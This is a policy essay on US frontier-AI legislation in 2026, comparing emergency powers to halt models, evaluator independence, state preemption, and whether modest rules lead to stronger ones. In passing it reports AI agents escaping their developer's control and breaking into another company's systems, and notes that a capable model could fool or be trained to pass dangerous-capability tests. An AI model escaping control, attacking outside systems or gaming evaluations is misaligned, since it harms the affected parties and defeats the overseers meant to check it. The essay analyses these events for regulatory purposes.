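The most detailed proposal for a formal power is the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists two more sponsors from each party. The bill is still in committee and, like the Sanders–Casar bill, will lapse in January unless Congress passes it first.

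The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce halt the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The definition of catastrophic risk uses the same figures as California's law, more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in damage, and "imminent" means present or impending. A stop would work as follows:

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination that the risk exists. If an outside evaluator finds such a risk first, it must refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours.
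2. The Secretary issues a provisional order, which takes effect as soon as the company receives it. The company normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem beforehand, but the Secretary can skip this step if there is no time.
3. The company has 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary must rule within 30 days of the request. At the hearing the Secretary has to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order.
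4. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. To continue the halt, the Secretary must issue a final order with written reasons, which lasts 90 days and is renewable.
5. The company can then challenge the final order in the federal district court in Washington. The judge may set it aside only if it is arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful.

A company could therefore lose the use of a model for up to 45 days before a court reviewed the evidence, unless it argued that the law itself was unconstitutional. That is more than twice as long as the June suspension. But the company would get reasons, a hearing and stated conditions for ending the order, none of which the June letter seems to have offered. The Secretary would also have to notify Congress within three days.

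An order would also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, so a company couldn't evade it by slightly altering the model. Each day a company disobeyed could cost it $10 million, and wilful violations could bring up to 10 years in prison.

The act, however, would let developers release a model without first passing an evaluation, unless the Secretary stepped in. The largest developers would have to hire an "independent verification organization", an outside evaluator licensed by the Commerce Department, to assess their safety measures at least every six months. If the evaluator recommended a correction, the developer would have 14 days to describe what it had done or planned to do in response. The bill would fine developers that didn't reply, but it leaves the deadline for making the correction to later regulations.

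Under the FRONTIER Act, evaluators would judge whether a developer had reduced catastrophic risk enough that a model's expected benefits outweighed the remaining risk. Nuclear regulators, by contrast, set a maximum rate of damage to reactor cores. The Act's standard would let a developer justify a higher chance of disaster by forecasting larger benefits, and forecasts of AI's benefits are at least as uncertain as forecasts of its dangers. Emergency orders avoid this problem because the Secretary would only have to find that the risk exists, without weighing it against benefits.

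### The other proposals

Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a Senate draft would go further by letting the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe. Companies could challenge the decision in federal court. The draft would also impose a duty of care, requiring developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The negotiators, Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar, had published no text by mid-September and were still discussing how much power to give the government.

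Anthropic's own draft became public on 16 October, when Politico reported that the company had been showing it to members of Congress. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the draft set the same casualty and damage thresholds for blocking a model. The risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to issue the order. The law firm Baker Botts, in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), noted that no incident recently disclosed by the leading laboratories had reached either threshold.

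Six weeks later, Amodei published a looser but stronger outline for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). It had five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, and a way to control the pace of the whole industry. He wanted the government to be able to block releases, internal training and internal use if they presented "an unacceptable risk to the public". He also asked for a well-defined administrative process to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls", a description that would fit his company's experience in June.

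| Proposal | What justifies a stop | Who decides | Models used only internally | Evaluators |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FRONTIER Act | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Commerce Secretary, with court review later | Covered | Developers hire from a licensed list |
| Senate draft | A judgment that the model is unsafe | Government, with a right to sue | Reports mention only releases | Negotiators disagree about who should test |
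| Anthropic's draft | Same figures, from three listed dangers | Federal judge, at Commerce's request | Covered | Registered with Commerce; developers may pay them |
| Amodei's outline | "Unacceptable risk to the public" | Government, under a defined process | Covered, including training | Government agencies or licensed organisations, plus embedded evaluators |

Other proposals give the government less power to stop a release. Under OpenAI's June plan, CAISI could not block one. The Institute for Security and Technology pointed out that staffing would also limit the value of CAISI's evaluations, since a late evaluation would not delay a launch. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body for frontier AI. Such a body could write better tests than legislators can, but it couldn't stop a model that failed them unless a law made its decisions binding.

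An older bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, would have the government do the testing. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced it in September 2025. According to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, it would create a mandatory testing programme in the Department of Energy within 90 days and fine developers at least $1 million a day for refusing to comply. At that minimum, a year of refusal would cost $365 million, less than half a percent of the $81 billion that Anthropic raised in its share sale. The FRONTIER Act's maximum fine for disobeying an emergency order is ten times higher, and its prison terms would probably deter executives more than either fine.

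Lifland supported the government's power to block models, but doubted that any procedure could remove the contested judgment calls Amodei wanted to avoid. He thought the science of assessing these risks was too weak. He concluded that the power had "many huge problems" but was better than trusting companies to weigh the risks of their own work. He would rather limit how much computing companies can use for AI research, which inspectors could measure without deciding whether a particular model is dangerous.

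The waiting period has some of this advantage too, since it would apply whether or not a model had failed an evaluation. But Amodei's version covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities" than earlier ones. Regulators would need a way to measure that, and a developer eager to use its new model would have a reason to call the improvement modest.

### The Hugging Face attack under each proposal

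The attack is a useful test of these triggers because nobody disputes that it was serious, yet nobody died and no public estimate puts the damage near $1 billion. OpenAI also never intended to release the model mainly responsible.

Under the FRONTIER Act, OpenAI would almost certainly have had to report it. The bill counts "loss of control" of a frontier model as a critical safety incident even if no harm follows, and gives developers 72 hours to report from the time they reasonably believe it has happened. California's law generally requires physical harm or catastrophic damage first. The FRONTIER Act lists its categories of critical incident, but deciding what counts as "critical" may still be difficult. The Institute for Security and Technology noted that the government has yet to settle which cyber incidents count as critical under a reporting law Congress passed in 2022.

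Stopping the model would have been harder, though possible. A model that evades its developer and carries out a cyberattack fits two types of conduct that the act covers. The Secretary would also have had to argue that the model presented a foreseeable and material risk of a far larger disaster, but would not have had to show actual losses of $1 billion. The argument might have succeeded, since hundreds of agents had just broken into another company, but OpenAI could have replied that it had already contained them. If that was true, the risk might no longer have been "present or impending", and the Secretary would have had to rescind any order.

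Anthropic's draft would probably have led to the same report. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, said the draft requires developers to report when a model breaks containment and gains access to outside systems. To halt the model, the Commerce Department would have needed to persuade a judge of an imminent risk on the same scale, while OpenAI's lawyers argued that the danger had passed.

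As reported, the Senate draft might have done nothing about a research model that its developer kept in the laboratory, because a power to block releases doesn't cover unreleased models. OpenAI's June plan has the same gap.

Amodei's outline would have given the government the strongest case. Officials could reasonably have called a model that attacked another company an unacceptable risk without having to predict 50 casualties. Companies would also have had to disclose serious incidents publicly. But "unacceptable" has no fixed meaning, and an administration hostile to a developer could apply it to a much less dangerous model. Preventing abuse would therefore depend mostly on the administrative process.

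A power that officials can use only after a proven incident would have come too late to prevent this one. The July outage was a better moment to intervene. None of the proposals clearly requires a company to report an outage on its own server, although officials could argue that agents breaking into that server was already a loss of control.

### The dispute over Anthropic's draft

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" and said it was more than other frontier laboratories had done, but he considered it weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Mowshowitz also thought it was weaker overall and was much angrier about it. He regarded the draft as the FRONTIER Act with some changes that strengthened it and others that weakened it.

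Cimino replied that the draft was an early attempt to put Anthropic's published ideas into legislative language, and did not include everything the company wanted in law. Mowshowitz answered that a circulated bill is a request, and that a company that starts with a compromise shows legislators it will accept one. By October, the recent incidents had made stronger terms easier to ask for.

Cimino and Mowshowitz disagreed most sharply about the role of courts. Cimino argued that the power to halt a model is substantial, so courts should guard against abuse by applying a meaningful standard of proof, though not one so high that officials can never use the power. He compared the arrangement to urgent action over workplace safety or chemical risks. Mowshowitz thought the comparison failed because those dangers are ordinary, whereas a mistake with frontier AI could be permanent. He wanted the government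 to take a model down first and argue afterwards. He also noted that under the workplace safety law, officials can get a temporary court order without notifying the employer.

That last point weakens both positions. If a judge can order a halt within hours on the government's evidence alone, going to court takes little time, and Mowshowitz has less reason to object to the judge. But if the draft lacks such a procedure, a halt would take longer than under the workplace safety law that Cimino cited to defend the draft. The amount of evidence the judge requires matters more. Evaluations of dangerous models are often inconclusive, so a demanding standard would favour leaving the model running.

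Cimino has reason to fear abuse, since Anthropic had lost two models for nearly three weeks over an unexplained concern. But the draft may not prevent a repeat. It would bar other federal agencies from suspending a model, but Cimino said it would not replace the government's export controls, which officials used in June. The FRONTIER Act has a similar gap. It would be the only way to restrict a model over imminent catastrophic risk, but officials could still cite another reason, such as foreign espionage.

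Cimino said that Anthropic had copied the thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion from California law and that it was "probably time to re-evaluate" them. Mowshowitz argued that the Hugging Face attack had shown they were too high, because it would not trigger anything. That goes too far if Cimino described the draft's containment rule correctly, since OpenAI would have had to report the attack. But Mowshowitz's objection holds for the power to stop a model, which still depends on the thresholds.

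Mowshowitz did welcome the power to halt internal use. He thought it would have been politically impossible before the summer, and that the Hugging Face attack had made it a practical demand.

### Who chooses the evaluators

Officials can act on a bad result only if somebody tells them. Mowshowitz pointed out that an evaluator picked by the laboratory would probably be the government's only source of information inside the laboratory. The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft both let developers pay for outside scrutiny but try to limit the money's influence. Anthropic's draft forbids payments that depend on the outcome of an evaluation. The FRONTIER Act has the same rule for its yearly compliance audits, and also forbids the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other.

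These rules don't address evaluators' hope of being hired again. Much like the auditors Saurous described to the California Senate, an evaluator on a fixed fee still knows that a developer can take next year's contract elsewhere. Critics call searching for the most lenient evaluator "evaluator shopping", and Cimino said Anthropic was still considering how to prevent it.

The FRONTIER Act would partly remedy this by revoking an evaluator's licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the evaluator had identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction that the developer failed to make. A lenient evaluator would be risking its whole business to please one client. But the rule might encourage evaluators to record every doubt to protect themselves, which would make the serious warnings harder to find, and it would apply only after somebody had discovered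 the failure.

An evaluator's main penalty would be losing its licence, because the bill protects licensed evaluators from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. A victim would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. This protection may be necessary, since few firms would accept the work if one missed danger could bankrupt them, but it removes the threat that normally makes insurers and auditors careful.

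Other provisions make it harder to hide a bad result. The evaluator must send its report to the government and the developer at the same time, and must disclose any limits on its access. The Commerce Department can order an extra assessment whenever it wants to check the findings. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on whether the evaluators were independent.

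The department could more simply assign the evaluators itself. The bill already lets it charge large developers fees to cover registering them, so Congress could fund evaluations the same way. Developers would still pay but couldn't choose a friendly firm. In the Senate, Klobuchar wants developers to work with government experts to test their models. That would remove the commercial pressure, but government testers face other pressures. After June, Anthropic might reasonably worry about an evaluator whose superiors were in a dispute with the company.

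Amodei proposes embedding evaluators who have roughly the same access as employees. They could see a problem, such as the May messages between OpenAI's agents, before a formal test. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised this access. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, praised the promise but said the companies were not fully keeping it, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property. He also worried more broadly about Amodei's first three principles. A company that follows the spirit of a required risk report will reveal embarrassing facts, as several have, but he couldn't see how to write the requirement to prevent an unwilling company from satisfying it with a worthless document.

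### What would happen to state laws

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers regarding disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and incident reporting. These are the main subjects of the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois. "New" could mean either obligations that states adopt later or any obligations that go beyond federal law, so courts might have to decide how much of the existing laws survives.

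Developers would have a year after enactment to publish their federal safety frameworks, and the largest would not need an evaluator until a year after the department had licensed the first one. The section overriding state laws has no delayed start. If it covers existing laws, California could lose the power to enforce its disclosure rules up to a year before the federal ones began. Congress could easily close this gap by starting the override when the federal duties begin.

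In exchange, the act would cover some developers that California misses. California's rules for large developers apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue. The federal framework and audit duties would start at $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years, which would cover a well-funded laboratory with few customers. That is an improvement, because a company doesn't need sales to train a dangerous model.

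Anthropic's draft would also override some state laws, although the company had written in June that without a strong federal law states should keep "full authority to legislate". Cimino defended the override in principle, saying that federal law should replace state law only if it is stronger and broader, and that some members of Congress won't vote for a bill without an override. He also promised to change the draft so that states would keep an important role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a laboratory's ability to shut down a model. Mowshowitz agreed that federal law should replace state law only if it is stronger and broader, but denied that the draft was.

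In his November essay, Amodei moved closer to the critics. He wrote that a federal bill should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas, and that complying with it should not protect companies from lawsuits. Mowshowitz strongly agreed with both points. Both are hard to reconcile with the October draft's approach to state law, so Anthropic will have to revise the draft if it wants legislators to treat the essay as its position.

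States also have a way to stop a developer without any evaluation law. The eight attorneys general suing OpenAI have asked the court to forbid further testing of advanced models until the company has adequate safeguards. They also want to bar it from creating self-improving models until it can ensure that those models share human values. The FRONTIER Act preserves general laws that don't single out AI developers, so it might not block this suit. Taken literally, though, a ban on testing would also stop the evaluations that OpenAI needs to show its safeguards are adequate.

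## Whether modest rules lead to stronger ones

The states' power to keep their transparency laws matters most if those laws are a first step. Many people who want to ban superintelligence supported the laws in California and New York, hoping that stronger ones would follow. Others worry that legislators who have passed a mild law will think they have dealt with the problem.

In *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations*, Michael Dickens, who writes about AI risk, considers mild regulations one by one. He wants an international agreement that bans superintelligence until someone can prove it safe, and he thinks weak rules will do little on their own to prevent extinction. They might still help bring about a ban by exposing frightening AI behaviour, giving governments the monitoring a ban would need, or getting politicians used to regulating AI.

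### What each weak rule could do

Dickens ranks dangerous-capability evaluations among the better light rules, though he thinks many safety advocates overrate them. The results would show policymakers what models can do, and a later law could make certain results trigger a compulsory shutdown. He thinks the tests themselves have only a small chance of catching a catastrophe in advance, because an AI clever enough to kill everyone could also fool a test. A developer that knows which abilities the testers look for can also train its model until it passes, and the danger may remain in a form the test doesn't cover.

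He calls requiring companies to publish safety frameworks a minor win, because most frontier companies already publish one and he expects them to drop their promises when the promises become inconvenient. Requiring companies to follow their frameworks might only lead them to write ones that commit them to little. Anthropic's conduct fits both worries. The company gave up its promise to pause unilaterally and, according to Calvin, wrote a weaker framework for legal compliance.

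Dickens expects less from incident reports than from evaluations because incident reports depend on luck. There may be no incident before it is too late, or nobody may notice it. Events in the summer of 2026 partly contradict this view, because incidents did more to change the politics than any published test result. But reporting laws didn't help much, since Hugging Face itself disclosed the attack on its systems.

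Dickens considers whistleblower protection a "free win" with a small effect. Insiders can move opinion. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) describes the panic after a researcher resigned from Anthropic in September and warned that AI could "kill all humans". But he gave a general warning after leaving, and the protections matter most to employees who stay and have evidence of a particular danger. California's law covers only employees whose job involves catastrophic risk, so an engineer who happens to discover a problem may have no protection under it.

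Some other rules are harder to classify. Dickens couldn't see what advance notice of large training runs would achieve by itself, though a government would need that notice to enforce limits on training. He thinks security rules strict enough to stop the theft of model weights would no longer count as weak.

### The cost of asking for little

The main drawback Dickens sees in campaigning for a disclosure law is that it takes time away from campaigning for a ban, which he thinks is usually the better use of that time. A public endorsement has almost no downside, however, if no stronger bill is competing for the same votes. He thought this was true of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. An endorsement might confuse a few people who thought the endorsing group wanted a global halt, but he expects most to understand.

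That argument is sound for a bill in its final form but weaker while legislators are still writing it. SB 53 came a year after Newsom vetoed a stronger bill, and *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that lobbying by the tech industry weakened SB 53 as well. Groups that promise their support early give up some of their power to resist such changes.

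Regulation fatigue is the risk that politicians will answer a later proposal by pointing to the rules they already have. Dickens found no clear evidence on whether this effect is stronger than the opposite one, in which a first law makes a second easier to pass. He concludes that weak rules are good and strong ones are "a lot better", but he calls his arguments for working on the strong ones "far from definitive".

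### Building the capacity to act later

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) support many of the same light rules but don't want a ban. They think AI could transform society within ten years, that nobody can predict its dangers well, and that governments need years to hire experts and set up secure ways of handling information. They therefore want governments to avoid heavy rules for now and spend almost without limit on building the ability to regulate competently later. They argue that a measure would be worth its cost even if it had a 95% chance of wasting the money.

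Winter and Bullock would start by requiring companies to publish some information and send the more sensitive part to a federal agency. Outside auditors would later check both. Such duties can be light. By their account, a rule proposed under President Biden would have required about five companies to each email the government every few months. They also want better-paid government experts, permanent funding for CAISI and broader protection for whistleblowers.

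One argument against writing details such as cost thresholds into statutes is that an agency can change them much faster than a legislature. SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Months after the bill was vetoed, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model, and the final training run of its base model had apparently cost less than $6 million. An older example is the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which Congress wrote to deal with home taping and which personal computers soon made mostly obsolete.

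Winter and Bullock also observe that regulatory systems are hard to change once a government has chosen one. They use this to argue against strict early rules, but a weak system can be just as hard to replace. More fundamentally, waiting until the need for regulation is clear works only if it becomes clear in time, and supporters of an immediate halt deny that it will.

A government can also have good information but no suitable power to act on it. Winter and Bullock left wider emergency powers out of their recommendations because they feared abuse, citing the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Two months later, officials used export controls to force two models off the market without publishing their reasons. Leaving out emergency powers therefore did not prevent the abuse they feared.

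### Rules aimed at the wrong danger

A 2023 LessWrong post, *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk*, uses four short stories to argue that heavy rules could increase the risk. In one, a safety researcher worries about a new model's abilities, which nobody has fully explored. Her manager orders her to fix its trouble recognising people with facial tattoos instead, because the regulator won't approve the model until she does. The law was written before the technique that worries her was developed.

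In the other stories, an agency refuses computing power to a harmless safety experiment while approving requests from large companies that know how to fill in its forms, an American ban moves research to less cautious countries, and a licensing law destroys open-source AI and leaves its market to three large companies. The author doesn't expect all of these to happen, and some are mutually exclusive, but thinks safety rules "will almost certainly be misdirected" because there are nearly as many theories of AI safety as theorists.

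Stories can show how a rule might fail but not how often it would. Alice's story is most convincing against a law that lists the tests a model must pass. It is less convincing against disclosure laws, which don't tell a safety team what to work on, although even these take up the team's time.

Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, says that organisations tend to do the minimum when they assess a system only to satisfy a law, which makes it harder for assessors to win support for deeper changes. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator who wrote AB 1405, draws nearly the opposite conclusion in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). She fears that companies will test for show unless strong legal requirements stop them. Both may be right, because a law that forces a company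 to test cannot easily make it want to find problems.

### What the foot-in-the-door studies found

In psychology, the foot-in-the-door effect is when agreeing to a small request makes people more likely to agree to a larger one. In a 1966 experiment by Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser, researchers asked Californian householders to display a small sign about safe driving. When someone later asked them to put a large, ugly sign on their lawn, 76% agreed, compared with 17% of householders who had heard only the second request.

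Later studies rarely found anything so dramatic. Dickens, relying on a 1983 meta-analysis of 15 years of research by Beaman and co-authors, reports that the evidence was mixed and sometimes showed the opposite effect. A year later, in *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies*, Dillard and colleagues estimated that the correlation between making a small first request and getting agreement to a larger one was 0.17 even under the best conditions. In a study with two equal groups, where half of all the people agreed to the larger request, that would mean 58.5% agreeing after a small first request and 41.5% without one. The effect also appeared only for requests that benefit others.

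Advocates who demand a ban and then settle for less are using the reverse tactic, known as door-in-the-face. *The Door-in-the-Face Persuasive Message Strategy* (2012), a meta-analysis of 35 years of research, found that the tactic had a correlation of 0.126 with people agreeing to a request. Its correlation with people doing what they had agreed to was 0.052, which was not statistically significant. If politicians behave the same way, asking for a lot first might increase promises of support more than actual votes.

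Neither result carries over easily to legislatures. Burger (1999), in *The Foot-In-The-Door Compliance Procedure*, attributes the effect to several processes, including people's view of themselves and their wish to be consistent. These processes work within one person, but a legislature has many members, and each election replaces some of them. Participants in the sign experiment also had no lobbyists urging them to refuse the second sign. New York and Illinois copied California, but their legislators had not voted on California's law.

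The wish to be consistent could still affect individual politicians. When Newsom ordered work on stronger rules in September, the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) cited SB 53 and other laws he had signed as proof that economic growth is "fully compatible with appropriate guardrails". Someone building on an earlier commitment would reason this way. But Newsom is also a likely presidential candidate responding to a frightened public, so he had other reasons to act.

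### Three older laws

American drug law is the most encouraging precedent. The Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906 banned false labels and made sellers disclose certain dangerous ingredients, such as opium, but it did not require anyone to test a drug. The agency that enforced it, later named the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), came to think the law too weak. The agency's supporters introduced a replacement in 1933, and Congress argued over it for five years.

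In 1937 a company sold an untested medicine, Elixir Sulfanilamide, that contained a poisonous solvent and killed more than 100 people. The FDA could seize it only because the word "elixir" wrongly implied that it contained alcohol. The next year Congress passed a law requiring companies to show that a drug was safe before selling it. But if the FDA raised no objection within a set time, the drug could go on sale.

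The same thing happened in 1962. Senator Estes Kefauver's drug bill had lost much of its strength in committee when Americans learned that thalidomide, a sedative, had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children abroad. An FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, had used the 1938 law to keep thalidomide off general sale in the United States. Congress then required companies to prove that drugs work and the FDA to approve each one. The disasters led Congress to act, but the earlier laws had created an agency that knew what the law lacked, and a bill was already pending. Moving from labeling rules to full approval took 56 years, which should not reassure anyone who expects superintelligence soon.

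With cigarettes, a modest law delayed stronger rules. In 1964 the Federal Trade Commission ordered tobacco companies to warn on packets and in advertisements that smoking could cause death from cancer. Congress replaced the order in 1965 with a law requiring a milder warning, on packets only. For about four years, the law also barred the commission and the states from requiring warnings in advertisements. Congress took cigarette advertising off television and radio in the early 1970s but did not let the FDA regulate tobacco until 2009.

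The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 failed to get many chemicals tested. It let about 60,000 chemicals already in use stay on the market. Before the Environmental Protection Agency could order a company to test one of them, it had to show that the chemical might be dangerous or that people were widely exposed to it. The agency often lacked that evidence because nobody had done the tests. Congress didn't overhaul the law until 2016.

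Three cases can't show how often weak laws are later strengthened, but they suggest what to look for in a new law. The drug law left Congress and the FDA free to demand more. The cigarette law took away a power that a capable agency was about to use, so hiring experts would not have helped. The chemicals law made it hard for officials to collect the evidence they needed to act. Similarly, California learns about internal risks only if a company chooses to look for them.

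### What has followed the first AI laws

| Date | Step | Direction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| September 2025 | California enacts SB 53 | Weaker than the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024 |
| Early 2026 | Utah's disclosure bill dies | No law |
| March 2026 | New York amends the RAISE Act | Closer to California's law |
| May 2026 | Colorado replaces its 2024 AI Act | Weaker |
| July 2026 | Illinois enacts SB 315 | Stronger, with yearly audits |
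| September 2026 | California enacts its auditor laws | Adds rules for auditors but no duty to hire one |
| November 2026 | California's expert panel reports | Much stronger, but only proposals |

Illinois is the best evidence that a modest law can lead to a stronger one. Its legislators modelled their bill on the California and New York laws and added compulsory audits. *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* (Schweikert, 2026) reports that the House passed it 110–0 on 27 May, so the Hugging Face attack in July can't explain the vote. Other events may have played a part. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (WTOP News, 2026) reports that at the signing the bill's House sponsor, Didech, cited an "AI-inspired mass shooting", an attack on a water utility and Anthropic's Mythos model.

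In California it is easier to see what events contributed. Newsom cited AI agents that had hacked other companies in his order. He also asked experts about a "kill switch", an idea from the bill he had vetoed. The order's other questions included whether outsiders should verify the documents SB 53 requires and whether to widen the law's definition of a reportable incident. The attacks seem to explain why he acted in September, and the existing law gave him something specific to amend.

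The panel went beyond those questions. According to *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), it recommended that the state set baseline standards and be able to cap the use of AI to build better AI, in addition to independent testing and a shutdown power. The panel also recommended cutting the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, the news site CalMatters reported. If the legislature passes even half of these recommendations, California will have gone from requiring disclosure to direct control in about two years.

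A third explanation is that public opinion drove both the weak laws and the stronger proposals. About three in four Californians surveyed in spring 2026, before the summer's attacks, said the government should require tests of advanced models. In Congress, the Sanders–Casar bill and the FRONTIER Act both appeared without an earlier federal transparency law, so stronger proposals evidently don't need a weak law first.

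Colorado and Utah show that a modest first law can be weakened or fail to pass. Colorado's 2024 law dealt mainly with discrimination in decisions such as hiring, not catastrophe. After xAI and the federal Justice Department sued, the state replaced it with a law based on notifying people, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). Utah's bill required little more than published safety plans, incident reports and whistleblower protection. The White House still called it "unfixable", and it died in the state Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The modest requirements did not win over opponents who objected to any state regulation.

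Its sponsor, the Republican Doug Fiefia, plans to try again next session. He told a panel in December that a proposed three-year override of state laws would stop states from responding to new risks, because "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The cigarette law supports his concern. Its ban on state advertising warnings was supposed to be temporary, but Congress included a lasting ban in the law that followed.

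The FRONTIER Act may avoid repeating this. On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a revised version that would preserve state laws that protect people more than the federal law does, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). She has not published the full text, and much will depend on who decides whether a state law is more protective. A state law could be stronger than the federal one in some ways and weaker in others, for example if it required yearly audits but set lower fines.

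## How advocates coordinate without an agreed policy

Advocates who want a stronger federal law than Trahan's don't agree on what it should contain. *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (Landau-Taylor, 2025) describes some who support laws requiring models to meet safety benchmarks and others who denounce such laws as safetywashing. Some want export controls to keep Western countries ahead of China, while others want a treaty with China. Ben Landau-Taylor, who studies industrial economics and belonged to the LessWrong community from 2012 to about 2016, thought they were united mostly by a belief that "Something Must Be Done".

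Advocates who disagree on policy have still won some fights together, usually by agreeing on something narrower, such as a one-sentence statement about the danger or opposition to a particular bill.

### Short statements

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement proposed no remedy, so both people who wanted to stop AI and people who were building it could sign. Its prominent signatories also made it easier for officials to raise the subject. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted it to the European Parliament that September. But signing did not commit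 the executives to anything, and all three companies went on to train much stronger models.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, was more specific in October 2025. Its statement called for a ban on superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement and strong public support for lifting it. Steve Bannon, once an adviser to President Trump, and Susan Rice, who advised Presidents Obama and Biden, both signed. None of the three chief executives did. Their absence probably mattered little, since a campaign for a ban was never going to rely on the companies. A bigger weakness was that the statement didn't define superintelligence or specify who would decide whether scientists agreed. Sanders and Casar had to write their own definition eleven months later, and rewrote it within weeks.

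The sponsors of the state frontier laws took a similar approach when they proposed their pact to the companies in September 2026. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026) called the summer's incidents "a warning shot", and the office of Sen. Scott Wiener stressed that the pact would not replace state, federal or international action. Legislators whose laws differ could therefore all support it without agreeing on the next law.

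### The letter to the Senate

On 16 September 2026, 20 organisations and five individuals wrote to Senate leaders negotiating a federal framework for AI. The letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), is the closest the movement has come to a common position on evaluations. Its signatories made three demands.

| Demand | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
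| The government, not AI companies, sets "mandatory, binding, and enforceable safety standards" | Holding developers only to plans they wrote themselves, as California does | What the standards require, which developers they cover, and the penalties |
| "Substantive, transparent, and independent evaluations" of models and their development, with compulsory audits | Voluntary testing, such as CAISI's | Who chooses and pays the evaluators, what they test for, and what counts as failing |
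| A strong federal minimum that states may exceed | Trading strong state laws for weaker federal ones | How to decide which of two laws is stronger |

The signatories asked for an "enforceable" standard, but not for a pause, a ban on superintelligence, a limit on computing power or the authority to keep a failed model off the market. An enforceable standard could include that authority, but a law that only fined the developer would also meet the demand. The letter therefore gave no guidance to senators, who were then arguing over how much authority the government should have to block models.

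The signatories never defined "independent" in their second demand. Under the FRONTIER Act, developers would hire their own evaluators from a licensed list, and someone who thinks this makes evaluators too dependent on their clients can't use the letter to prove it. The third demand is much more useful for judging bills. Anthropic's October draft would override some state laws, and a senator could see at once that this conflicted with the demand.

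The signatories include Consumer Reports, which tests products for shoppers; Common Cause, which campaigns on elections and government ethics; and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. All three endorsed the claim that advanced AI presents "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks". In 2023 that claim came mainly from researchers and executives.

People who want far more than the letter asked for signed it too, including Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. Two of Kokotajlo's colleagues, Westover and Sheffield, later rejected case-by-case regulation altogether, which is hard to reconcile with a letter that asks for evaluations of models. The signatories avoided most of the dishonesty that Leahy and Gabe complained of in 2023, because they described their demands as a minimum. Readers can tell that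 some signatories want more, but not which ones or what they want.

PauseAI and ControlAI are not on the list. Nothing in the letter shows whether they refused or nobody asked them.

### Agreeing on what to block

The coalition has done best when opposing a proposal. In June 2025 Republican senators tried to use the budget bill to stop states from enforcing AI laws for several years. More than 130 organisations, many of them concerned with children's online safety or consumer protection, wrote to the Senate against the plan, and senators voted 99 to 1 to remove it. The organisations could work together without agreeing on how to regulate AI because they agreed that states should be able to regulate it.

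Supporters of the override thought the coalition had misled senators about the override's effects. Alliance for the Future's *After Reconciliation* argued that the proposed text already let states enforce general laws on safety, privacy and child welfare. This exception addressed part of the concern about children. But SB 53, which California enacted that September, applies only to AI developers, so it wasn't that kind of general law. Groups worried about children probably helped save catastrophe-related laws that many of them had no particular interest in.

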